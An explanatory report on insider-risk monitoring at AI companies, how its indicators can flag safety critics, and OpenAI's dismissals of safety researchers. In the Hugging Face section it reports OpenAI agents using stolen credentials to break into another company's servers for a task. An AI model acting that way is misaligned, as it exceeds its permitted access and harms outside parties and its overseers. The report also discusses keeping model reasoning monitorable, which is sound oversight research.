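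Once an employee joins, the company limits her access to what her job requires. The researcher whose test result is missing from the risk report can run the new model but can't copy its weights. She can read her own team's results but not another team's training code. These limits apply to everyone, whatever they think of management, and they work even against a thief nobody suspects.

The company also keeps logs of what people do with their access, such as logins, opened files, downloads and door-badge swipes. Security teams use three main kinds of software on these records. Security information and event management (SIEM) gathers logs from across the company in one place for analysts to search. Data-loss prevention (DLP) scans for confidential material leaving by email, upload or memory stick. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) builds a baseline of each person's normal activity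 and flags departures from it.

Many programmes also use behavioural indicators, which are signs in a person's conduct that might precede harm. The fullest recent description of how software finds them is *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), guidance for defence contractors from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an American association of security agencies' staff, contractors and academics. The guidance describes software that builds a baseline for each employee from login habits, file access and communications. Language analysis can also search internal messages for early signs of disengagement or intent to cause harm.

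The software usually combines these signs into a score. Suppose a company assigns 40 points for copying confidential files to a private account, 15 for reading files outside one's current project, 15 for a new contact at an outside organisation, and 15 for an angrier tone in messages. An analyst gets an alert when someone's score reaches 75. The researcher copies her test log to a private account, reads other teams' old risk reports to see whether results have gone missing before, and emails a former colleague at a testing group. Her score is now 70, too low for an alert. Then she writes in the team chat that she no longer trusts the leadership, which raises her score to 85, and the analyst gets an alert.

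Her message would not have set off an alert by itself, but it led to one for acts the company would have overlooked in a more cheerful employee. Copying the files may well have broken a rule, but a colleague who did the same and kept his temper would have broken it too.

An analyst then triages the alert, quickly deciding whether to close it or look further. Most alerts should end there. If this one doesn't, an investigator collects more of her records, talks to HR and the legal department, and may interview her. The company can then do nothing, warn her, cut her access, dismiss her or call the police. The investigator will probably find something, because few people's records look clean after a month of close reading. An investigation that began with a false positive can uncover a real breach of the rules that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

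### Signs that fit a thief and a worried researcher

INSA says software can help sort disengaged employees into types. These include people who have lost their jobs, people whom an outsider is manipulating without their knowledge, and "angry employees", who are frustrated and may lash out or leak data in protest. The early signs INSA lists include changes in tone, shifts in what someone accesses, and dips in productivity.

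The table lists common indicators alongside what the researcher is doing. Most of the indicators come from INSA. The one for conflict at work comes from older research on sabotage, and the one for outside contacts is a standard part of counterintelligence and export-control checks.

| Indicator | Why security staff look for it | What the researcher is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Disgruntlement | A grievance can be a motive for theft or sabotage | She thinks the company is hiding a danger |
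| Changed tone in messages | It may show detachment or hostility | She has stopped joking in the team chat and asks for answers in writing |
| Conflict with managers | Many saboteurs quarrelled at work beforehand | She has refused to put her name to the risk report |
| Outside contacts | A rival or a foreign state may be recruiting her | She has consulted a lawyer and a former colleague |
| Bulk reading of documents | Thieves often collect material before they leave | She is checking earlier reports for other missing results |
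| Falling output | She may be about to resign | She is spending her days on the complaint |

A sensible adviser would recommend much of what the researcher is doing, and following that advice more carefully makes her fit the insider-risk profile more closely.

Software that compares employees with their own past behaviour makes insider-risk programmes more likely to flag critics. An employee who becomes worried starts to behave differently, so her record shows a sudden change. A spy who has copied a few files every week since his first day shows no such change, because the copying is part of his baseline. Companies can partly fix this by comparing employees with others in the same job, but a safety researcher who investigates her own company will still stand out.

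INSA acknowledges that the signs are unreliable. It warns that software can misread behaviour, asks for human analysts to interpret the results, and says that companies should not treat every disengaged employee as a threat. It suggests responding to an angry employee with "proactive engagement or HR intervention", which is much better than an interrogation. But it also tells companies to notice every pattern of disengagement and assess it "through a risk lens". The guidance doesn't address the possibility that an employee might be angry for a good reason, and it doesn't mention whistleblowing. An analyst who followed it would try to calm the researcher down, and might never ask whether her test result was missing.

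Some indicators separate the two groups much better. On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia, and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), he used a staff AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was also in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that agents arrested him days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia.

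Alfozan has not stood trial, and by mid-October prosecutors had not charged him with espionage. If the accusations are true, the useful warning signs were things he did, not opinions about OpenAI. The warning signs in Linwei Ding's case at Google were also actions. He uploaded files to a personal account for about a year and had founded a company on the side.

### Five thousand employees and 350 flags

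In an example with invented numbers, a company has 5,000 staff, of whom 10 are malicious, 400 are open critics and 4,590 are neither. Its insider-risk tool counts dissent as an indicator, so it flags 40 per cent of the critics, along with 60 per cent of the malicious staff and 4 per cent of everyone else.

The tool therefore flags 350 people, of whom 6 are malicious, 160 are critics and 184 are other staff. Under 2 per cent of the flags are correct. Critics make up 8 per cent of the staff but 46 per cent of those flagged.

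The tool is fifteen times as likely to flag a malicious employee as an ordinary one, but nearly all its flags are wrong. Only one employee in 500 is malicious, so a small error rate among the other 4,990 produces far more false flags than correct ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Even if a tool caught all ten malicious employees and flagged critics no more often than anyone else, less than 5 per cent of its flags would be correct.

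Now suppose the company tells its supplier to drop dissent from the score. The tool then flags critics at the same 4 per cent rate as other harmless staff. In one version of this change in the table, the tool still catches six malicious people. In the other, it misses one whom it had caught only because of his angry messages.

| | Dissent counted | Dissent dropped, same catch | Dissent dropped, one more missed |
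|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious staff flagged (of 10) | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Critics flagged (of 400) | 160 | 16 | 16 |
| Others flagged (of 4,590) | 184 | 184 | 184 |
| Total flags | 350 | 206 | 205 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Critics' share of flags | 46% | 8% | 8% |

The flags become more accurate in both versions. They would remain more accurate than before until the tool caught only three of the ten malicious staff, so dissent would have to be a very good indicator for including it to improve accuracy.

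A security chief might fairly reply that accuracy is the wrong measure. In the last column, the company avoids 144 unnecessary enquiries but misses one more thief, and one thief who takes a model's weights could do more damage than all those enquiries. However, if an analyst needs two hours for each flag, the company also saves 288 hours. The team could spend that time on more careful checks of file transfers, which might catch the missed thief and some of the four whom the tool never flagged.

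Counting dissent also affects the analysts. After months in which nearly half of the people flagged are critics, they may well come to associate criticism with trouble. None of the critics in this example is malicious; the tool flagged them because someone had configured it to look for dissent.

These results depend on the assumed rates, and no frontier developer appears to have published its own. A company that gives attitude little weight might flag critics only slightly more often than other employees. The example also assumes that nobody is both a critic and malicious. If two of the ten malicious people were also open critics, about one critic in 200 would be malicious, compared with one in 500 employees across the company. Dissent would then indicate a higher risk, but about 99.5 per cent of critics would still not be malicious.

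### Why security teams look at grievances anyway

Some people who betray their employers were angry first. INSA cites an employee of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's spy agency, whom prosecutors accused in 2025 of trying to share classified information out of anger at President Trump. He had worked in the agency's insider-threat division. A 2005 study by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University examined 49 cases of insiders sabotaging computer systems and found that 85 per cent of the insiders had a grievance beforehand. Many had also turned up late, argued with colleagues or done poor work.

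Those findings justify some attention to grievances, but they give the share of saboteurs who had a grievance. An analyst assessing a flagged employee needs the share of aggrieved employees who turn to sabotage, which is tiny in any company where people complain about their managers. Anger is also a more likely motive for sabotage than for theft or spying. An engineer who sells training methods to a rival, or takes them to a better-paid job, may have no complaint against the employer, and a spy has good reason to seem content.

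Security staff also point out that a flag only prompts an analyst to look. INSA says analysts should treat the software's output as "decision support, not definitive judgments". If an analyst opens the researcher's file, sees that she has a complaint pending and closes the alert within ten minutes, the researcher loses nothing and never learns of it. Most flags in a well-run programme probably end that way, and a company that needed proof before it could look at anyone would rarely catch anyone.

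This defence weakens if a flag has consequences before anyone reviews it. INSA lists automatic access restrictions among the possible responses to a suspected threat. If the researcher loses access to the test log on the night the alert fires, she can't finish her complaint, and the company may release the model before her access is restored. INSA also concedes that overly intrusive monitoring damages morale. An engineer who knows that software scores the tone of her messages may keep quiet about a test that looks wrong, even though a company that builds dangerous models needs to know about it.

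The strongest argument for the security teams is that weak security is itself a safety risk, because a thief can strip the safeguards from a stolen model. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, based on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, describes weak security at the company. For years, anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because the company kept most of its code in a single repository. The repository's size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain all of its code or the model weights.

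The same report weakens the case for treating dissent as a warning sign. Employees had complained about these weaknesses to OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with rivals. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on the problem. A tool that scored complaints about management would have flagged the employees who were trying to get the company to improve its security.

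The safety argument supports restricting employees' access much more than it supports monitoring their moods. After Alfozan's arrest, researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter controls on what employees can access.

### What AI companies are known to do

OpenAI's programme is the best documented, although much of the evidence comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. In 2025 the company dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, which guards model weights and other secrets against employees. Zafar reports in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* that the company confirmed the dismissals to The Information and said it needed to adapt to a wider range of threats as it grew. Its later hiring suggests that it was changing the team's staff rather than scaling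 back the programme.

By July 2025 OpenAI had tightened its security controls and begun to vet staff more closely. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which draws on a Financial Times report, describes a system called "tenting", under which only people admitted to a project may see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI used tenting for its model o1, developed in 2024. It also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive labs, blocked internal systems from connecting to the internet without approval, and physically cut some systems off from outside networks. The changes sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025 that OpenAI suspected had learned from ChatGPT's outputs.

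Staff found that tenting made it harder for teams to work together. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, adding that the company later became better at admitting people only to what they needed. Tenting is a sound defence against theft and doesn't single out critics, but it can make concerns harder to raise. If eight people are in the tent, only they can notice a missing test result, and whoever reports it has little anonymity. A researcher who asks a colleague outside the tent whether a result looks right breaks a security rule.

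In August 2025 OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security. Constantin, summarising a later Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has also hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence agencies to watch its staff in "internal risk" roles. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

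Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes OpenAI's advert for a senior global security investigator. Candidates need at least eight years' experience, a US government security clearance and skill with the three kinds of monitoring software. They would use logs, access records, public information and interviews to piece together scattered signals and look for threats before an incident happens. The pay is $230,400 to $500,000 plus shares. In early 2024, OpenAI advertised for a more junior insider-risk investigator, with three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000.

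Anthropic's advert for an internal-risk investigator describes similar work. The investigator would handle technical alerts, run cases from beginning to end, look into outsiders who might be targeting staff, and hold "sensitive interviews" with employees. Anthropic also expects the investigator to use its model Claude to work faster. That could help critics if Claude finds an innocent explanation sooner, or hurt them if it makes it easy to read everything a person has written.

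Some companies look for leakers with traps instead of profiles. In 2008 Tesla sent its staff emails that looked identical, but each copy had its own pattern of single and double spaces between sentences, so a published copy would identify its recipient. Elon Musk described the method in 2022. This kind of trap doesn't flag employees just for being angry, because it identifies only the recipient of a leaked copy. But it exposes someone who leaked for a good reason as readily as someone who leaked for money.

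These sources show that the companies vet staff, limit access, monitor activity and employ investigators who have tools to score behaviour, but not that any frontier developer counts criticism against an employee or uses software to read the tone of messages. INSA wrote its guidance for defence contractors, and no AI company is known to have adopted it. It is reasonable to infer that AI companies' programmes flag critics, given how such software generally works and the overlap between the two sets of signs, but a company could refute this by publishing its list of indicators. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed the researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", but the dismissals don't establish how the company's monitoring treats dissent.

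### What Security Level 5 would ask of staff

Pressure for stricter programmes will probably grow. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have listed 38 ways to steal or misuse an AI model's weights and defined five levels of security against them. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to withstand the most capable governments. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project to write a standard for SL5. It has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies. The task force says current best practice does not reach SL5. It wants American companies to be able to reach that level within three to six months of deciding to, and it has a working group on personnel.

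In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo lists bribery, extortion and planting a candidate in a job among the threats from people. Nevo wants two US agencies, one responsible for cyber defence and the other for security clearances, to develop a screening process for staff with access to sensitive systems. Companies would harden every route to the model weights, including those their own employees use. They might limit how fast data can leave, make people work through a vetted interface instead of handling the files directly, and keep the most sensitive systems off any network.

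Nevo also wants to protect staff. Employees would have a clear procedure for telling the government about threats or suspicious approaches, and the few who could undermine a system's security on their own might need special protection. Each quarter, government teams would attack the companies' defences, sometimes using an employee's login, to find out what a rogue insider could do.

Most of these measures would not harm critics. A limit on how fast anyone can copy the weights stops a thief without anyone having to judge employees' loyalty, and a test using an insider's login examines the system rather than the employee. Screening is the measure that could harm critics, and Nevo doesn't say what the screeners would look for or how they would treat someone who had complained about safety.

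Nevo notes that stricter screening may need exemptions from employment law, and points to American nuclear regulation as a precedent. American nuclear plants psychologically assess workers who have free access to sensitive areas, and train supervisors to watch for troubling behaviour. But the American nuclear regulator also requires plants to let workers contest a loss of access, and forbids retaliation against those who raise safety concerns. An AI company that adopted only the screening would leave out these protections.

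### The US government's part in vetting

In June 2026 the American government offered to help AI companies vet their staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days, a period that ended in early October. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", as well as sharing intelligence about threats and carrying out joint test attacks on the companies' defences. Companies don't have to accept the help with vetting, and the memorandum doesn't describe it, set a standard for it or mention employees who raise concerns.

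A company might well want the government's help with vetting, because an intelligence agency may know that an applicant's business partner works for a foreign government, which no private background check would reveal. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that California law also makes private checks harder. If an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character or background, it must tell the person what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. One counterintelligence specialist told a Senate committee that companies can't run proper checks for foreign influence under those terms, because a candidate should not see that kind of assessment. Just Security suggests the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access.

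That would solve the companies' problem, but an employee could lose access without ever learning why if the government had confused them with someone else or an informant had lied about them. Most people would discover such a mistake by reading the copy of the report that California guarantees them.

Just Security also proposes that companies match the depth of vetting to the harm someone could do. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government lists. People who use unreleased models, or test them for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks or weapons, would face a closer look at their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something like a security clearance, with questions about foreign influence and money troubles, followed by repeated checks.

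This scale is sensible because it spares most employees and concentrates on those who could do the most damage. But the researcher's job puts her in the middle tier. Testing models for dangerous abilities gives her access to dangerous material and also makes her one of the people most likely to find something worth reporting. Safety staff will therefore face much of the closer vetting, even if nobody intends to target critics.

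### Foreign staff

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and ended its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Just Security reports that officials had earlier suggested banning foreign employees from accessing frontier models, but left the ban out of a June executive order because industry objected.

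The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had already told a court in March that Anthropic's reliance on employees with ties to China was among the department's concerns, according to Washington Post reporting excerpted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). The Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused its terms over limits on military use. The concern may have been sincere, but given the dispute, security may not have been the only motive for raising it.

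Alfozan's arrest in October revived the argument. Some investors and executives said the industry should concentrate on hiring Americans, and OpenAI employees discussed on the company's chat system whether the government might press it to stop hiring foreigners. Such a policy would be very damaging. Just Security cites an estimate that, in July 2023, about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. It would also be a crude way to screen employees, since most of Ding's and Alfozan's colleagues from the same countries had done nothing wrong.

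Just Security proposes judging people by their conduct and contacts instead of their nationality, an approach modelled on American arms-export rules. Those rules let companies screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their nationals or business ties. This is fairer than a ban based on nationality, but a researcher who flies home to one of those countries every year to see her parents has two such contacts, the regular travel and the continuing contact with nationals.

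If she then complains about a risk report, a simple scoring tool would count the complaint as a grievance, add it to her foreign contacts, and score her higher than an American colleague with the same complaint. She also has more to lose, because her right to stay in the country may depend on the job. If the government advised the company to cut her access, she could not rely on NSPM-11 to challenge it because, like most presidential directives, it ends by stating that it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

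## Safety staff dismissed over information handling at OpenAI

OpenAI has dismissed safety staff over their handling of information in two publicly known episodes, in spring 2024 and autumn 2026. Five people lost their jobs, and at least four dispute the reasons. Their cases resemble that of the hypothetical researcher but are harder to judge, because the messages, logs and policies that could settle them belong to OpenAI or were on the employees' own phones.

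### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people. He discussed his firing on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, and Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises his account.

Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key technical secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly told him it was helpful. After a major security incident at OpenAI a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board apparently pressed management about security. Management made clear it was very unhappy with him, and human resources gave him a formal warning.

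Directors oversee management, so sending them a list of security holes is not a leak, even though the list is sensitive. Executives can still reasonably dislike learning from the board that a junior employee has gone over their heads, especially if they never had a chance to correct his mistakes. The warning would be easier to defend if it concerned how he sent the memo, or contents that directors should not have received in that form, but its text is not public.

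OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner several months later. This became public in April 2024, when The Information, citing one unnamed person, reported that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. The Information said it was unclear what the two had leaked. Izmailov's dismissal is often mentioned alongside Aschenbrenner's, but there is too little public evidence to tell whether he had raised any concerns.

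### The document and the questions about loyalty

Aschenbrenner said the immediate cause of his dismissal was sharing a document about "preparedness, safety, and security measures" with some outside researchers. He said staff did this all the time and that he had removed anything sensitive. OpenAI reportedly objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. AGI usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Aschenbrenner replied that the timeline was already public, because OpenAI had published its aim of solving alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, within four years.

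His reply is good but incomplete, because a public research target is the date by which OpenAI hopes to have a solution, and an internal planning date is when it expects to need one. Still, a rival could have guessed the planning date from the public target and would have gained very little from the document. If OpenAI objected only to that line, it had a poor reason to dismiss anyone. The company may have objected to other passages too, but the document is not public.

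Aschenbrenner also told the podcast that OpenAI said it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo. If so, his report to the board contributed to his firing, regardless of what was in the document he shared. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer, but it told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. No published letter or recording shows which account is right.

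Aschenbrenner said that before his dismissal, a lawyer questioned him about his views on AI progress and AGI, how much security AGI needed, and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing "during the OpenAI board events". The board had removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, then reinstated him within days after nearly all the staff signed a letter demanding it. Aschenbrenner was one of the few who had not signed.

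Some of these questions are normal in a leak investigation. An employee who thinks the government should take over AGI, for example, might have a reason to pass documents to officials. Questions about a whole team's loyalty, or about one man's conduct during a boardroom fight, are much harder to connect to whether a document contained secrets.

Company politics at the time made the questions look worse. The Information described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. It also noted that the two dismissals were among the first staffing changes to become public after Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. Some people at OpenAI may therefore have had a motive to dismiss Aschenbrenner, but no public evidence shows that they acted on it.

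Other staff also warned that OpenAI's security was weak, so Aschenbrenner seems to have been right about the problem. That doesn't show he handled the later document properly.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to ABC News, they did this to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had six days inside the company, which critics thought was too short. METR published a detailed report in late August.

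The three people OpenAI dismissed that autumn all worked on safety. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical point of contact for the investigation. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, also worked on it. Jasmine Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute and helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

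On 1 September, The Information published an article about the technique behind Astra, OpenAI's newest model, and the concern it had caused. On 12 September, Altman publicly promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". CNBC reported that all three researchers posted on X that month, either calling on AI companies to slow down or raising safety concerns (cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

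OpenAI dismissed the researchers about two days later, and The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. On 8 October the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees. OpenAI replied on X the next day.

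### Contact with METR

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told him this in person, not in writing. He answered, "Talking to METR was my job." OpenAI has not confirmed the reason he gives. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

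If Korbak is right about what he heard, the dispute must be about what he told METR, since OpenAI had chosen him to talk to METR. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information in OpenAI's inquiry concerned the architecture of its infrastructure. METR might well have needed such information, because investigators who want to know how agents escaped need to know how the test environment connects to everything else. A hacker would want it too, so OpenAI could have had a serious reason to limit what Korbak passed on, even to an organisation it had invited in.

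Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They say Korbak made "every effort" to act within the policies as they stood at the time, which is a little weaker than saying he complied with them. OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies". Both statements could be true if OpenAI had a clear general rule on confidential information but never settled how it applied to METR. The terms of METR's access, any written instructions to Korbak and his messages to METR would probably show whether this was the case, but none of them is public.

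### Keeping AI reasoning readable

Balesni's case concerns a problem that the whole industry shares. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. People or monitoring software can read this text, called the chain of thought, and sometimes catch a model preparing to do something harmful. A developer can lose that check by changing how it trains a model, or by building one that does more of its reasoning in numbers nobody can read. A company that avoids such a design may fall behind a rival that uses it, so Balesni was working on commitments that several companies would make together.

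Balesni could not do that without talking to people elsewhere. According to Korbak and colleagues, he discussed the work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The quotation appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a Fortune opinion piece (Koch, 2026).

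Executives can support a project without approving every document shared outside the company. This project also carried an unusual risk, because discussing which designs would be impossible to monitor could easily reveal which ones OpenAI is considering. But if he was sharing too much, the managers he kept informed would probably have stopped or at least warned him. His messages to them would show whether they knew what he was sending.

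OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the subject. Koch points out that the company released GPT-6 Astra two days after its chief scientist said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor, and that OpenAI's paper describes Astra as harder to monitor. Korbak had worked on finding the cause of that decline. Someone at OpenAI might therefore have found the two researchers inconvenient, but this isn't evidence that anyone did. OpenAI says it agrees with them about keeping advanced models monitorable.

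### An executive's email

Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She says she told the executive "within minutes" and asked IT again to remove the access.

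This dispute is the easiest to check because OpenAI should have her requests to IT, her message to the executive and a log of what she opened. If those records match her account, dismissing her for that one click would be very harsh, and it would be natural to suspect another reason. If the log shows that she read or forwarded many of the executive's messages, the dismissal would look more justified.

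The reason Wang reports for her firing involves no outsider, so her case also doesn't fit the usual summary that OpenAI fired three people for talking to an outside safety group. In one of its first statements, quoted by Nolan, OpenAI said the researchers had violated its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. The word "accessing" may have referred to Wang.

### The leak to The Information and other rumours

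The three researchers deny being the source for The Information's article on Astra and say they don't know who was. They add that the article damaged their work on limits that companies would adopt together. That is plausible, since companies are less likely to discuss their designs frankly when the details might reach the press. But someone else with the same goals might have thought publicity would help, so this makes it less likely that the researchers were the source but doesn't rule it out.

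Korbak and colleagues also mention a rumour about a "shared board-level memo". They say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them, and they believe it is based on a mistake. The company's quoted statements do not accuse them of sharing a board memo or of leaking to The Information. Both stories spread when OpenAI had said that something serious had happened but not what it was. Neither should count as a finding against the researchers.

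### Signal messages and personal phones

Another possible reason emerged later in October. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, were set to delete messages automatically. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

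Disappearing messages look bad in a leak investigation because they destroy the record of what someone shared, and OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lists using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. But many people who worry about hackers delete their messages out of habit. Redwood was also one of the two groups OpenAI had let in over the summer, so talking to someone who worked there was not suspicious in itself.

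The setting is not evidence of what the messages contained. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. The deleted messages might have been the best evidence for or against this claim. An employee who deletes messages to protect a confidential conversation may later be unable to prove it was harmless.

### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI's public account has become more severe but not much more specific. On 1 October it said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". By 9 October it described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, according to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as writing that it dismissed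 them after "a thorough investigation".

OpenAI also gave TechCrunch an internal memo attributed to a research leader. Bot Mutiny, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, says the memo praised the researchers' contributions to safety, accepted the recommendations in their letter and denied retaliation: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three broke, how the dismissals happened or how it protects employees who raise concerns.

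Employers rarely discuss dismissals in public, lawyers advise against it when a lawsuit is possible, and a company can't easily describe a leaked secret without leaking more of it. These are ordinary reasons for saying so little, but they wouldn't stop OpenAI from naming the policy, and they don't explain why it would give Korbak his reason only in conversation, if that is what happened.

The denial deserves some weight. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July letter on slowing automated AI development. If the company were dismissing people simply for voicing concern in public, it would have had hundreds of people to dismiss. Balesni believes the dismissed staff lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's "near-term interests", but he has published no document that supports this view of the company's motives.

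However, a company can truthfully deny that it ever fires people for raising concerns and still fire them for discussing those concerns with outsiders. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them something close to this. The distinction may do little to reassure safety researchers whose jobs include working with outside experts.

### Reactions, and what has happened since

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, an early commenter, has argued for stronger whistleblower protection and had no obvious reason to side with OpenAI. He declined to judge the dismissals until more facts were known. According to Nolan, Bullock wrote on X that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and that there probably shouldn't be one, but that this did not make the dismissals right.

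Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called the dismissals "outrageous" before either side had given any detail. Three advocates wrote the Fortune piece: Koch, who runs AIWI, the group that advises AI whistleblowers; Alex Turner, who resigned from Google over its Pentagon contract; and Amber Scorah, who also helps whistleblowers. They argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. That is a fair point about the timing, but a promise to give METR access does not let each employee decide what METR sees.

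On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman. They asked him to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November and to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. According to Constantin, they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The members wrote on their own behalf and cannot compel anyone to answer.

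The same letter cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. This is troubling evidence of how OpenAI treated an internal warning, but it doesn't explain why the company dismissed these three people.

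Two official inquiries into OpenAI began at about the time of the dismissals, but neither is about them. California's attorney general issued a subpoena as part of an investigation into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The researchers had asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict outside evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI announced that four outside groups, including METR, would embed assessors in the company. But safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the access is narrower than Altman's promise had suggested.

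Apollo Research, another of the four groups, has said that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

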